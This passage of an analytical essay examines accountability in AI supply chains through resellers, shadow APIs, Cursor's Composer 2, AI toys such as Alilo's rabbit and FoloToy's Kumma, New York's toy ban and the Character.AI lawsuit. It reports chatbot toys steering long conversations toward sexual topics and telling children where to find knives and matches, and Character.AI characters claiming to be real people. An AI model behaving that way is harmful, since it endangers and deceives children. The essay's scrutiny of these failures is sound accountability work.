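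This reply is right about products but does not excuse a developer from testing for severe misuse. OpenAI could ask whether gpt-oss could help a novice make a biological weapon without knowing about any particular customer. It had to know what the model could learn, and it was better placed than anyone else to find out. Under Suchman's argument, a developer with a partial view still has to answer for what it can see from its own position.

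The developer is best equipped to run the test but not necessarily the best judge of the result, because it usually wants to release the model. METR would prefer that developers publish their risk thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests sharing updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations. Under that arrangement, OpenAI could have kept control of the dangerous training work while others checked whether the model had passed.

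The start-up in METR's example would need its own test, because only the start-up knows what biology it has added, and OpenAI may never hear of the new version.

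## Resellers and hosts: when developer and product cannot see each other

A base developer can lose track of who uses its model even if it never publishes the weights. The account that sends requests may belong to a reseller with many customers, and the developer may not know who those customers are.

Alilo, a toy company whose parent is in Shenzhen, sells a talking plastic rabbit for children as young as three. WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station that tested the rabbit in 2026, reported that the box says the toy uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. But OpenAI told the technology site Ars Technica in December 2025 that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. If the box is right and OpenAI's records are complete, the toy must be reaching the model through somebody else.

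### Alilo's talking rabbit

OpenAI's statement followed tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year. Landymore recounts in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that one conversation with the rabbit began with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King* and ended with a list of sexual fetishes. The rabbit defined a sexual term when the researchers asked, then introduced others unprompted. Reaching such subjects took 20 minutes, so someone who tried a few quick questions might have thought the toy was safe.

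PIRG asked OpenAI how other companies were using AI models for children. OpenAI replied that its policies require those companies to "keep minors safe", that it offers them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors its service for violations. An intermediary would weaken all of these protections. Alilo might have agreed only to the reseller's terms, and the reseller might not have passed on the tools. OpenAI could still scan the requests, but it might miss the problem, because an answer about sex can be acceptable for an adult and the request may not show that it came from a toy.

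Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". PIRG tested the rabbit again for its November 2026 report and got more sexually explicit answers, along with advice on where to find knives, bleach and plastic bags, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). PIRG concluded that any fixes Alilo had made were not enough. When WSB-TV asked the rabbit where to find matches, it refused once, but another time it suggested a kitchen drawer and offered to explain how matches work. Alilo's parent company did not reply to the station's request for comment.

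Alilo could have found this out without knowing how GPT-4o mini was trained, by holding the same long conversations with the toy before putting it on sale. It chose to sell the toy for three-year-olds, and PIRG had told it what to look for a year before the second test.

### How OpenAI could miss a toy that uses its model

The following route for a child's question is one possibility inferred from how APIs work, not an established fact about Alilo.

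1. The toy records the child's speech and sends it to a server run by Alilo or a contractor, where software turns it into text.
2. The server adds instructions, such as to talk like a friendly rabbit, and sends everything to a reseller.
3. The reseller forwards the request to OpenAI from its own account, among the requests of its other customers.
4. The answer comes back the same way, and the toy reads it aloud.

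OpenAI would see the words of the request but would attribute them to the reseller. A search of its records for Alilo's domain would find nothing, even though the toy really did run on GPT-4o mini. Other arrangements could produce the same result:

| Possible explanation | Is the box right? | What OpenAI's records would show |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller forwards Alilo's requests to OpenAI | Yes | The reseller's account and its combined traffic |
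| A cloud company licensed to host the model supplies Alilo | Yes | Perhaps nothing, because the requests go to the cloud company |
| A contractor opened the OpenAI account | Yes | An account in the contractor's name |
| The reseller supplies a different model without telling Alilo | No, though Alilo believes it is | Nothing from the toy |
| Alilo uses a different model and knows it | No | Nothing from the toy |

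The intermediary may be doing nothing improper. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud with OpenAI's agreement. A contractor that builds voice software for several toy brands could have good reasons to use one account for all of them.

PIRG considered similar explanations for another company, FoloToy, which makes the Kumma teddy bear. FoloToy advertised OpenAI models after OpenAI said it had cut off the company's access. PIRG suggested that the advertising might be false, that FoloToy might have regained access through a new account, or that it might be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, as Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Using an open-weight model would not make Alilo's box accurate, because OpenAI has not published the weights of GPT-4o mini.

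Talking to the rabbit is a poor way to tell which of these explanations is right, because many models could give the same bad answers. Alilo could settle the question by naming its supplier. A single reseller between the two companies is enough to put the toy beyond OpenAI's accountability horizon, but the reseller could identify Alilo from its customer list.

### Cursor's Composer 2

The companies behind the coding model Composer 2 knew about one another, but its users did not know about all of them. Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, launched the model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

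In a response that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. According to Moonshot, it had trained the base model and Cursor had continued the pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text or code. Cursor had then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. A third company, Fireworks AI, hosted the platform that Cursor used for the reinforcement learning and for running the model. Moonshot called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership".

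Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, which would mean Cursor used roughly three times as much as Moonshot. The EU uses this kind of comparison to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's legal duties.

Robinson's figure is a good reason not to rely on any safety tests of Kimi K2.5 when judging Composer 2. It is much weaker evidence of how far the model's safety changed, or in which direction. Qi and colleagues' experiments showed that a small share of the computing power can make a large difference. Spending three-quarters of the computing power on programming could also leave some of the base model's faults in place.

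Like other fine-tuners, Cursor was in the best position to test for such changes, and it knew its customers would use the model on their own code. Fireworks ran the model, so it could probably monitor the load and cut off access, but it had less reason to know what Cursor wanted the model to do. Moonshot could test its own base model and warn Cursor about any faults it found. Its statement covers training, hosting and permission to use the model, but not who tested Composer 2 for safety.

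### What the Kimi licence required

Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence. According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the modified licence required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface. Cursor's reported revenue was above $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, about eight times the revenue threshold.

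Some Moonshot employees initially accused Cursor of violating the licence, but they deleted their posts before Moonshot described the partnership as authorised. A model's owner can agree separate terms with a customer, so Cursor may have had permission to leave the name out. Moonshot did not say in its statement whether the agreement covered this. Cursor may therefore have met its obligations to Moonshot even though its users did not know which model they were using.

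The display rule is about credit, but following it would also have been useful for safety. If Cursor had displayed the name Kimi K2.5, a business that used Composer 2 and then read about a security flaw in Kimi K2.5 would have known to ask Cursor whether its model had the same flaw.

For this purpose, however, the thresholds apply to the products where naming the model is least needed. A product with 100 million users attracts people who will examine it closely, as Cursor's users did. A small toy company could build on the same model without reaching either threshold, even though far fewer people would be in a position to notice which model it used. A rule written for safety would also cover small products and require the exact version as well as the name.

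### Resellers that may supply a different model

A product that names its model can still be wrong if a reseller has misdescribed what it sells. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give customers indirect access to well-known models without the official providers' regional restrictions. The study identified 17 of these services in 187 academic papers. The most popular one had more than 5,900 citations and 58,000 GitHub stars (a form of bookmark) by December 2025.

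The researchers audited three services they considered representative, comparing them with the official APIs on usefulness, safety behaviour and model identity. They checked identity by fingerprinting, which looks for patterns in a model's answers that distinguish it from other models. A reseller can give a model any name, but making one model answer like another across many questions is harder.

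The researchers found widespread differences in behaviour between the shadow and official services. At some of the access points they audited, the fingerprints were consistent with a false claim about which model was being served. This is evidence of substitution in some cases, but it does not show that most shadow APIs sell fake models. The audit covered only three of the 17 services, and a reseller can change a model's answers without replacing it, for example by adding its own instructions or running an older version.

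The application builder may care less about why a model differs than about the fact that it does. Suppose the pharmacy chain tests a model's advice on doses and finds it accurate, and the reseller then switches to a cheaper model under the same name. The chain's test results no longer apply to the model its customers use. If a customer is harmed, the chain will probably complain to the developer named in its contract, and that developer will find no record of the conversation.

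Researchers who rely on these services have a similar problem. A study that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests may credit or blame a company whose model never answered the questions. The paper warns of damage to both research and the official providers' reputations.

Some shadow services claim to comply with relevant rules, but outsiders cannot verify these claims. Independent platforms have begun testing for substituted models. An application builder can also test for them by sending a fixed set of questions at regular intervals and investigating when the answers change noticeably. This works best if the builder has reliable answers from the official service for comparison, and it will miss a reseller that switches models only occasionally.

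### Naming the model

The reseller is the only party that always knows which model it supplies, so its most obvious duty would be to tell customers. It could name the developer, model, version and host, list any instructions or filters it adds, and give notice before changing any of these. This should take little effort, since the reseller already has the information. A dishonest reseller could lie, but a written statement would give the customer something specific to check and a basis for a claim if it proved false.

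The toy maker would then have to pass the information on. In January 2026 the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026), together with PIRG and dozens of other organisations, complained that toy companies say too little about which models they use, how they test their products and what safeguards they have. Their letter supported two U.S. senators who had asked six toy makers, among other things, whether anyone independent had tested their toys and whether they shared data with the companies supplying the models. Alilo was not among the six. A standard label would cover every toy company, including any with a problem that questions to selected companies can miss.

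### Checking customers

Many providers ask their direct customers very little. PIRG tried signing up as a developer with several of them and reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions". They asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms in less than 15 minutes each.

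The providers' terms differ more than their checks on customers do. OpenAI allows companies to use its models in children's toys and makes those companies responsible for keeping children safe. Google, which develops the Gemini models and sells access to them through its cloud, forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online that were described as running on Gemini. Those descriptions could be false, like the claim on Alilo's box, but Google would have to investigate to know. Its stricter rule gives children little extra protection if it does not ask what its customers are making.

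R.J. Cross, who directs PIRG's work on online life, thinks an AI company should at least have a list of customers who say they are making products for children. The company could then require longer tests of those products, switch on stricter filters and look more closely at unusual conversations. Customers could lie to stay off the list, but many would have no reason to, and the company would find it easier to justify cutting off any who lied.

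When a developer asks whether a product is for children, a reseller can truthfully answer that it sells software services and has no such product. The question is useful only if the reseller also asks its own customers, and they ask theirs. Cobbe and colleagues expected a provider's checks to reach only a step or two along the chain. A contract requiring each reseller to repeat the questions and keep the answers would extend these checks further, but the developer would depend on resellers that earn money by accepting customers.

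The developer enforces such a contract mainly by suspending the reseller, which also cuts off every other business the reseller supplies. OpenAI says that its rules apply to every developer using its API, but if Alilo's requests come through a reseller, OpenAI might hesitate to suspend that reseller over a single toy. A better contract would let OpenAI require the reseller to suspend one customer within a fixed time, and let OpenAI suspend the reseller itself only if the reseller refused.

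### Passing on reports of harm

A parent who hears the rabbit say something alarming will probably complain to Alilo or to the shop. Somebody has to pass the complaint on before the reseller can examine the conversation or the developer can learn that its model is in a toy. Likewise, if OpenAI discovers that long conversations weaken a model's safeguards, a warning to its direct customers will not help a toy company two steps away unless the reseller forwards it.

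The PIRG tests would have been a good start for such a report. PIRG identified the toy, described the kind of conversation that caused the problem, and gave the model's name as it appeared on the box. OpenAI could have sent these details to its resellers and licensed hosts and asked whether any of them supplied Alilo. A reseller that kept a record of its customers' products could have answered quickly.

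Resellers may resist sharing their customer lists, because a developer could use them to win those customers. They could reduce this risk by telling the developer only a product's purpose and intended age group, and naming the company only after a serious incident. Their incident reports would also need to protect children's privacy. Cross told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that a toy's recordings may already go to its manufacturer, the AI company and possibly further companies. A report can describe the fault and the circumstances without sending a child's recordings to every business in the chain.

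### The shops that stopped selling the toys

Retailers eventually acted on Alilo's rabbit. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. They had found more than 50 on Amazon's U.S. site. Many of the listings advertised the toys for children as young as three but also gave an age setting of 16 to 18. By 3 December, Amazon had removed toys from Alilo and at least seven other brands, according to Fairplay. Walmart and Macy's also stopped selling new AI toys for children, as Wingfield (2026) reports in *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns*.

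Amazon says brands must now get its approval before selling AI toys and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay welcomed the change but said a few toys had slipped through and it was unclear how the approval process would work. California lawmakers have gone further, banning the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 2027. New York has passed a similar five-year ban for children 12 and under, which starts in February.

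Amazon had no special knowledge of the model inside the rabbit and did not need any to act. It knew who was selling the toy and for what age, and PIRG had published what the toy said. Amazon could also impose a penalty that Alilo would notice. But it acted nearly a year after PIRG's first tests of the rabbit and within days of the campaigners' letter, which suggests that public pressure was a large part of the reason.

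Removing the rabbit from sale does not affect the ones that families already own. The campaigners asked retailers to warn those families and offer refunds. Whoever supplies the model could do more, because the rabbit's chatbot, for which Alilo charges $4.99 a month, needs a server to answer each question. A reseller or host could cut off the chatbot in every rabbit at once if it knew which of its accounts belonged to the toy.

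## The Kumma teddy bear: an adult chatbot in a children's toy

OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo, but it did have one with FoloToy, the Singapore company behind a talking teddy bear called Kumma. The day after a consumer group published what the bear had been saying, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, though Kumma was back on sale within weeks. The two companies were within each other's accountability horizon, so the case shows how much a supplier can do when it knows its customer.

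### PIRG's tests

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which also tested Alilo's rabbit, published its first tests of chatbot toys on 13 November 2025 in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). It bought four toys. FoloToy sold Kumma, a soft bear with a speaker zipped inside, on its own website for $99 without stating an age range. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the AI model of that name, was for ages 3 to 12, and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, was for ages 5 to 10. The fourth toy could not stay online long enough to test.

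The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. They raised the last three subjects early in a conversation and again in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Age setting | Dangerous objects | Mature subjects, early on | Mature subjects, long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Curio) | 5 | Declined most questions but said where to find plastic bags | Often said it was not sure and changed the subject | Kept to its limits, for example on weapons |
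| Miko 3 | 5 | Declined most questions but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the user to an adult | Remembered too little for a long conversation to develop |
| Kumma (FoloToy) | None | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject | Discussed many sexual subjects explicitly |

Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Its early answers gave information along with some caution. When asked where the knives were, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and added that a child should get an adult to help. In one longer conversation that began with *Peppa Pig*, a researcher brought up the word "kink". The bear explained the term, listed several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations it raised explicit subjects that the researcher had not mentioned.

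Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask these questions in the same way. In the most explicit conversation, the researcher introduced several sexual topics and kept asking about them. The toys also sometimes gave different answers to the same question, so the published answers are only a sample. The tests therefore cannot measure how often a child playing with Kumma would have heard something harmful, but they show that its safeguards could fail badly and that two competing toys resisted similar questions much better.

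Some of that difference probably came from the toymakers. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its rocket may have used a model from the same supplier as the bear. But neither Curio nor Miko says exactly which model it uses, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the toymaker's own safeguards.

FoloToy could have known that long conversations were a risk. In August 2025, OpenAI said publicly that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. Miko 3 largely avoided this problem because it retained little of what the user had said. FoloToy could have made Kumma start a new conversation every few minutes, although the bear would then lose details such as a child's favourite colour and be less fun to talk to.

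Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, found the problem in other AI toys too. It judged 27% of the answers in its tests unsuitable for children, even though all the toys had some safeguards. That percentage depends on what the testers asked, so it is not an estimate of what children hear in ordinary play.

### One week of auditing

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG's report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI said FoloToy had violated policies that forbid using OpenAI's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". It did not disclose the terms of the suspension. FoloToy took all its products off sale and told PIRG that it was carrying out a company-wide safety audit.

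FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement". Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, quotes the company as saying that it had improved its content moderation and deployed stronger safety rules through its cloud system. He was sceptical, and suggested that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with a newer model.

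It is unclear which model Kumma switched to. FoloToy's web portal lets customers choose the AI that powers their bear, and Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the options. He concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. However, eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the news agency AFP found FoloToy stating on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

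The two descriptions could both be true. Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so it could have supplied the default chatbot while the portal offered other models. Both descriptions came from FoloToy, and neither proves which model was answering. In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

OpenAI's statement is the best evidence about FoloToy's own account, and it suggests that Landymore was wrong to think OpenAI had restored access. But it cannot rule out that FoloToy got access through a second account in another name or through a reseller, for the same reasons that OpenAI's records could not show what was inside Alilo's rabbit. We therefore don't know what has powered Kumma since November 2025.

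The bear itself improved. PIRG said that FoloToy had made changes after its audit (Combs, 2025), and when PIRG tested Kumma again that December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. In PIRG's November 2026 tests of seven toys, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice. Alilo's rabbit and a stuffed panda from GoLabs still failed those tests.

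FoloToy could presumably apply the new rules to bears it had already sold because the chatbot runs on a server, whereas a company recalling a toy with lead paint has to get it back from each family. But another toymaker could not be sure which change to copy without knowing whether the new model or the new rules made the difference.

### Age limits for users and for developers

OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it allows companies to put those models into toys for much younger children. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* calls this a gap in AI companies' policies, because the age limits apply to users but often not to the developers who build on the models.

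R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich of PIRG investigated the gap in a March 2026 report. They found more than two dozen toys online that sellers advertised as running on leading AI models. More than 20 used ChatGPT, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, although an advertisement is weak evidence of which model a toy uses.

In the same report's sign-up test, only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors, and PIRG built simulated bears within minutes. The test measured how easily a developer could start but did not follow a product through months of sales. A provider that asks nothing at sign-up could still notice later that a customer's requests seem to come from children.

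OpenAI leaves toymakers responsible for keeping children safe, but says that it runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, here to detect harmful use) and acts against developers who break its rules. A reasonable argument for this division of work is that a toymaker can restrict the subjects a toy discusses, write instructions suited to a five-year-old and test the finished product. A general-purpose chatbot's age limit does not account for these safeguards. PIRG itself acknowledges that chatbots built for a specific educational purpose might help children learn, and cites a study in which one improved primary school pupils' English.

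Cross replied that it makes no sense for companies that have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots to let "anyone with a credit card" build a children's product on the same technology. Park (2026), PIRG's president, also objected to AI companies outsourcing child safety to businesses the public knows nothing about.

The critics have the stronger argument in Kumma's case. Different rules for users and developers are defensible if developers add protections that the original chatbot lacks, but somebody has to check that they have. PIRG could not tell whether OpenAI requires developers to use its tools for detecting harmful content. OpenAI could let toymakers use its models and still require evidence of testing before a toy goes on sale, which would cost far less than if OpenAI tested every toy itself.

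### What each party could have done about Kumma

Requests to GPT-4o passed through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have set its classifiers to a stricter standard for a toy maker. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report made the problem public, and it has not said whether its systems had flagged the company before then.

OpenAI could also have based rules on its own warning about long conversations. For example, it could have required every children's product to pass a set of hour-long test conversations, or limited how much of an earlier conversation the model received. These measures would make toys less capable, but they would address a known weakness without OpenAI having to understand each toy in detail.

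FoloToy had the clearest duty to test, because it chose to put the chatbot in a teddy bear. Like Alilo, it could have tested the toy in long conversations, as PIRG did, before the first sale. It would have needed to repeat this for every model in the portal. When PIRG switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match while telling the user that matches were for grown-ups.

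FoloToy let its customers choose among several models, and may not have seen that as leaving a safety decision to them. A parent using the portal was effectively choosing the toy's AI supplier. Few parents could know how GPT-4o and Mistral's model compared on questions about matches, and a list of model names would not help them. FoloToy could have offered only the models it had tested in the bear, or only one.

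FoloToy was also the seller, and a check by Amazon would not have stopped it from selling Kumma through its own website. When a toy is sold through a marketplace, the retailer can demand test results before listing it. Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, compares Amazon's new checks to the screening it might usually apply to fire extinguishers and life jackets. Ten days earlier, Amazon had told campaigners that outside sellers had to comply with the law, but no law specifically covered what a chatbot toy could say, so this requirement offered little protection.

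Parents could decide not to buy the toy, stay in the room while their child used it, or look at its conversations if the maker provided them. Testing it themselves would have been less useful, because Kumma's worst answers came late in long conversations and a few questions might have produced only mild ones. Buyers also get little information about how AI toys work, as Fairplay and PIRG complained to toymakers. Children could do even less, and in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), Rachel Franz of Fairplay called it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm."

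PIRG, which had no part in making or selling the bear, found the problem by buying one and talking to it. This is awkward for the view that the parties in the release chain will discover dangers from their own positions. FoloToy and OpenAI both had better access, but PIRG had a reason to look and no sales to lose.

Suchman's argument still applies to the two companies, because neither can claim that the fault was beyond its view when an outsider with $99 could find it. But her recommendation that makers learn from people who use their technology would not have been enough without someone willing to publish the results. FoloToy explained itself to PIRG and lost some sales, and OpenAI had to defend its policies to journalists. In Bovens's terms, PIRG was a forum that could question both companies and damage their reputations but could not compel either to answer.

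Public authorities can compel companies to answer questions. In September 2025, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots might affect children and teenagers. *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office, describes a March 2026 request by two senators that the FTC investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were deceptively marketing unsuitable AI toys. Together, the order to AI companies and the request about toymakers covered both sides of the hand-off. A family might also have a product liability claim if a toy injured a child.

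### Why suspension was a weak penalty

Suspension is the strongest measure an API provider has against a single customer, and OpenAI quickly suspended FoloToy. If the portal's other models kept working, the bear could still run without GPT-4o on Mistral's model, which had given the instructions about matches and which OpenAI had no power over. FoloToy also said it had found a new supplier, Coze, and was selling the bear again at the same price.

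Cobbe and colleagues describe providers as powerful because their customers depend on them. Kumma is a partial exception, because FoloToy had designed the toy so that one chatbot could replace another. A company that can replace its supplier in a few weeks has less to fear from suspension than one whose product stops working without that supplier. The design is good protection if a supplier goes out of business, but it also protects a careless toymaker from a supplier that objects to its product.

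Providers could make suspension more effective by telling one another about serious cases. A new supplier would then know to ask what FoloToy had fixed and to test the bear before connecting it. A shared blacklist would go further, but it could put a toymaker out of business because of one provider's mistake, and competing AI companies might use it to exclude customers for commercial reasons. Sharing the evidence and letting each provider decide would be safer.

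OpenAI could also publish what a suspended developer must do to return. FoloToy's audit lasted a week, and the public had only the company's description of it. If an independent tester had to repeat the conversations the bear had failed before any provider restored access, the toymaker would have a reason to fix the bear and the next supplier could check the results. This would still depend on suppliers cooperating, including some in other countries.

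### New York's ban on chatbot toys

New York's legislators passed a five-year ban on chatbot toys, which does not depend on identifying the model or persuading its supplier to act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 24 November 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that at the signing she warned parents about toys "saying harmful things, planting ideas". The law takes effect 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027, too late for the Christmas shopping season.

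The main provision of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans manufacturing, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing or selling a chatbot toy in the state. The bill defines a chatbot toy as a children's toy with a built-in or integrated "AI companion", as existing state law defines that term. Hughes reports that the ban covers toys marketed to children aged 12 and under and applies to both online and physical shops.

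The bill's main provision puts the duty on the companies that make, distribute and sell the finished toy. FoloToy could not sell Kumma to a customer in New York, and a shop could not stock it. A parent who bought one would break no rule, and the company that trained the model would have no duty under this provision unless it also did one of the prohibited things. The words "developer" and "reseller" appear in the bill only where it excludes them from the definition of a user.

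The enforcement provision is harder to interpret. It lets the state's attorney general seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proving that the toy injured anyone. But it refers to violations by an "operator", which the bill defines as a party that operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy. FoloToy would clearly qualify. A shop that only sells boxed bears breaks the prohibition but may not be an operator, so it could be difficult to fine.

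The bill leaves unclear whether the same definition also covers companies further up the supply chain. A court could decide that OpenAI supplies only a model and that FoloToy turns it into a companion. It could also decide that a reseller offering a ready-made chatbot for toys "provides" the companion, even if it never handles the toy.

A ban is easier to enforce than the checks that failed with Kumma. A shop can find out whether a toy holds open-ended conversations by switching it on, without knowing whether the answers come from GPT-5.1 or Coze. The toymaker also can't avoid the ban by changing supplier, because it applies whichever model the toy uses.

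The disadvantage is that safety tests no longer affect whether a company may sell its toy. Kumma did well in PIRG's latest tests and Alilo's rabbit did badly, but New York will ban both. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 instead wanted chatbot toys off sale until independent testing showed that they were safe. That would give a toymaker a way back to the market and a reason to pay for the tests.

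Supporters of a complete ban can answer that a toy could pass PIRG's tests on sex and knives and still be unsafe in other ways. Miko 3 refused most dangerous questions, yet when a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would be "very sad". Nobody yet has long-term evidence of how such companions affect young children's friendships. A pause makes more sense for that kind of uncertainty than for a fault that a toymaker can find in an afternoon. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, presented the moratorium as a chance to act before the toys became common.

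A temporary ban is more useful if someone studies the question while it lasts. The New York State Senate's original bill included a section on a study by several state agencies, but the amended version does not. The ban expires in February 2032, and legislators could then face the same decision with little more evidence than they have now.

The ban also does not clearly cover toys that families already own. The acts it prohibits all concern making and supplying the toy, not running the chatbot for a bear sold last year. Another New York law, which Hochul signed in October 2026, may matter more for children who already have these toys. It forbids companies to offer children certain unsafe chatbot features, including sexually explicit conversations and features that encourage emotional dependency.

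Campaigners want other states to follow New York. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) quotes their argument that corporations cannot be relied on to decide whether children's toys are safe. The Kumma case supports their distrust, since FoloToy sold the bear for $99 before fixing faults it could have found itself. The case also shows that a toymaker can fix such faults quickly once an outsider has tested the toy.

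## Character.AI, Google and product liability: can a supplier further up be sued?

A family harmed by a chatbot can sue the company that sold it, but a supplier further up the chain may have more money and may have known more about the danger. Megan Garcia made one of the first attempts to hold such a supplier liable. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the start-up behind the Character.AI app, along with its two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters.

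In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claims against Google, which had asked her to dismiss them before any evidence was heard. At that stage, a US judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so her ruling did not decide whether Google had done what Garcia alleged or whether it was liable.

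### What Garcia alleged

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida takes its facts from Garcia's complaint. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology, but they left that November to found Character Technologies and launched their app about a year later.

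In May 2023, Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran its model. In return, Google received a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024, about five months after Setzer's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the company's model and rehired both founders.

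Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Garcia's complaint criticised the app's design as well as the conversations. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and many of its characters insisted that they were real people.

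### Liability for a part

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. Florida's courts extend this rule to makers of parts, following the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law.

Suppose a company sells thermostats to a kettle maker. If a defective thermostat sticks and a kettle boils dry and starts a fire, the thermostat maker is liable. It can also be liable for a thermostat that works, if it took a substantial part in designing it into the kettle and the two companies put it where steam could not reach it. But if the kettle maker bought a working thermostat from a catalogue and put it in the wrong place, only the kettle maker is liable. According to the Restatement's commentary, this limit exists because sellers of parts would otherwise need enough expertise to check all their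 customers' designs.

Google argued that the app contained none of its proprietary parts and that it had not substantially participated in integrating any. All the defendants also argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected the characters' output.

Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the missing age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech.

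She then considered whether Google had supplied a part. She wrote that Google had supplied nothing if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. She compared this with a case in which generic drug makers copied a brand-name drug's label, which did not make the brand's owners component suppliers. But she let the claim continue because Garcia also alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it.

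Conway treated Google as a participant in the design mainly because of its cloud service, without which, according to Garcia, the app could not have existed. She contrasted this with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker but was not liable for how they fitted into the car.

This is the least convincing part of her reasoning. Designing seats with a carmaker sounds like closer involvement than supplying computers to a start-up, and a company can supply computers without having any say in whether an app checks its users' ages. The allegation that Google built the original model is a better basis for the claim, but Garcia made it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

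### Aiding and abetting

Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing by Character Technologies. To support this claim, she had to allege that the start-up did something unlawful, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial help. Alleging only that Google should have known would not be enough.

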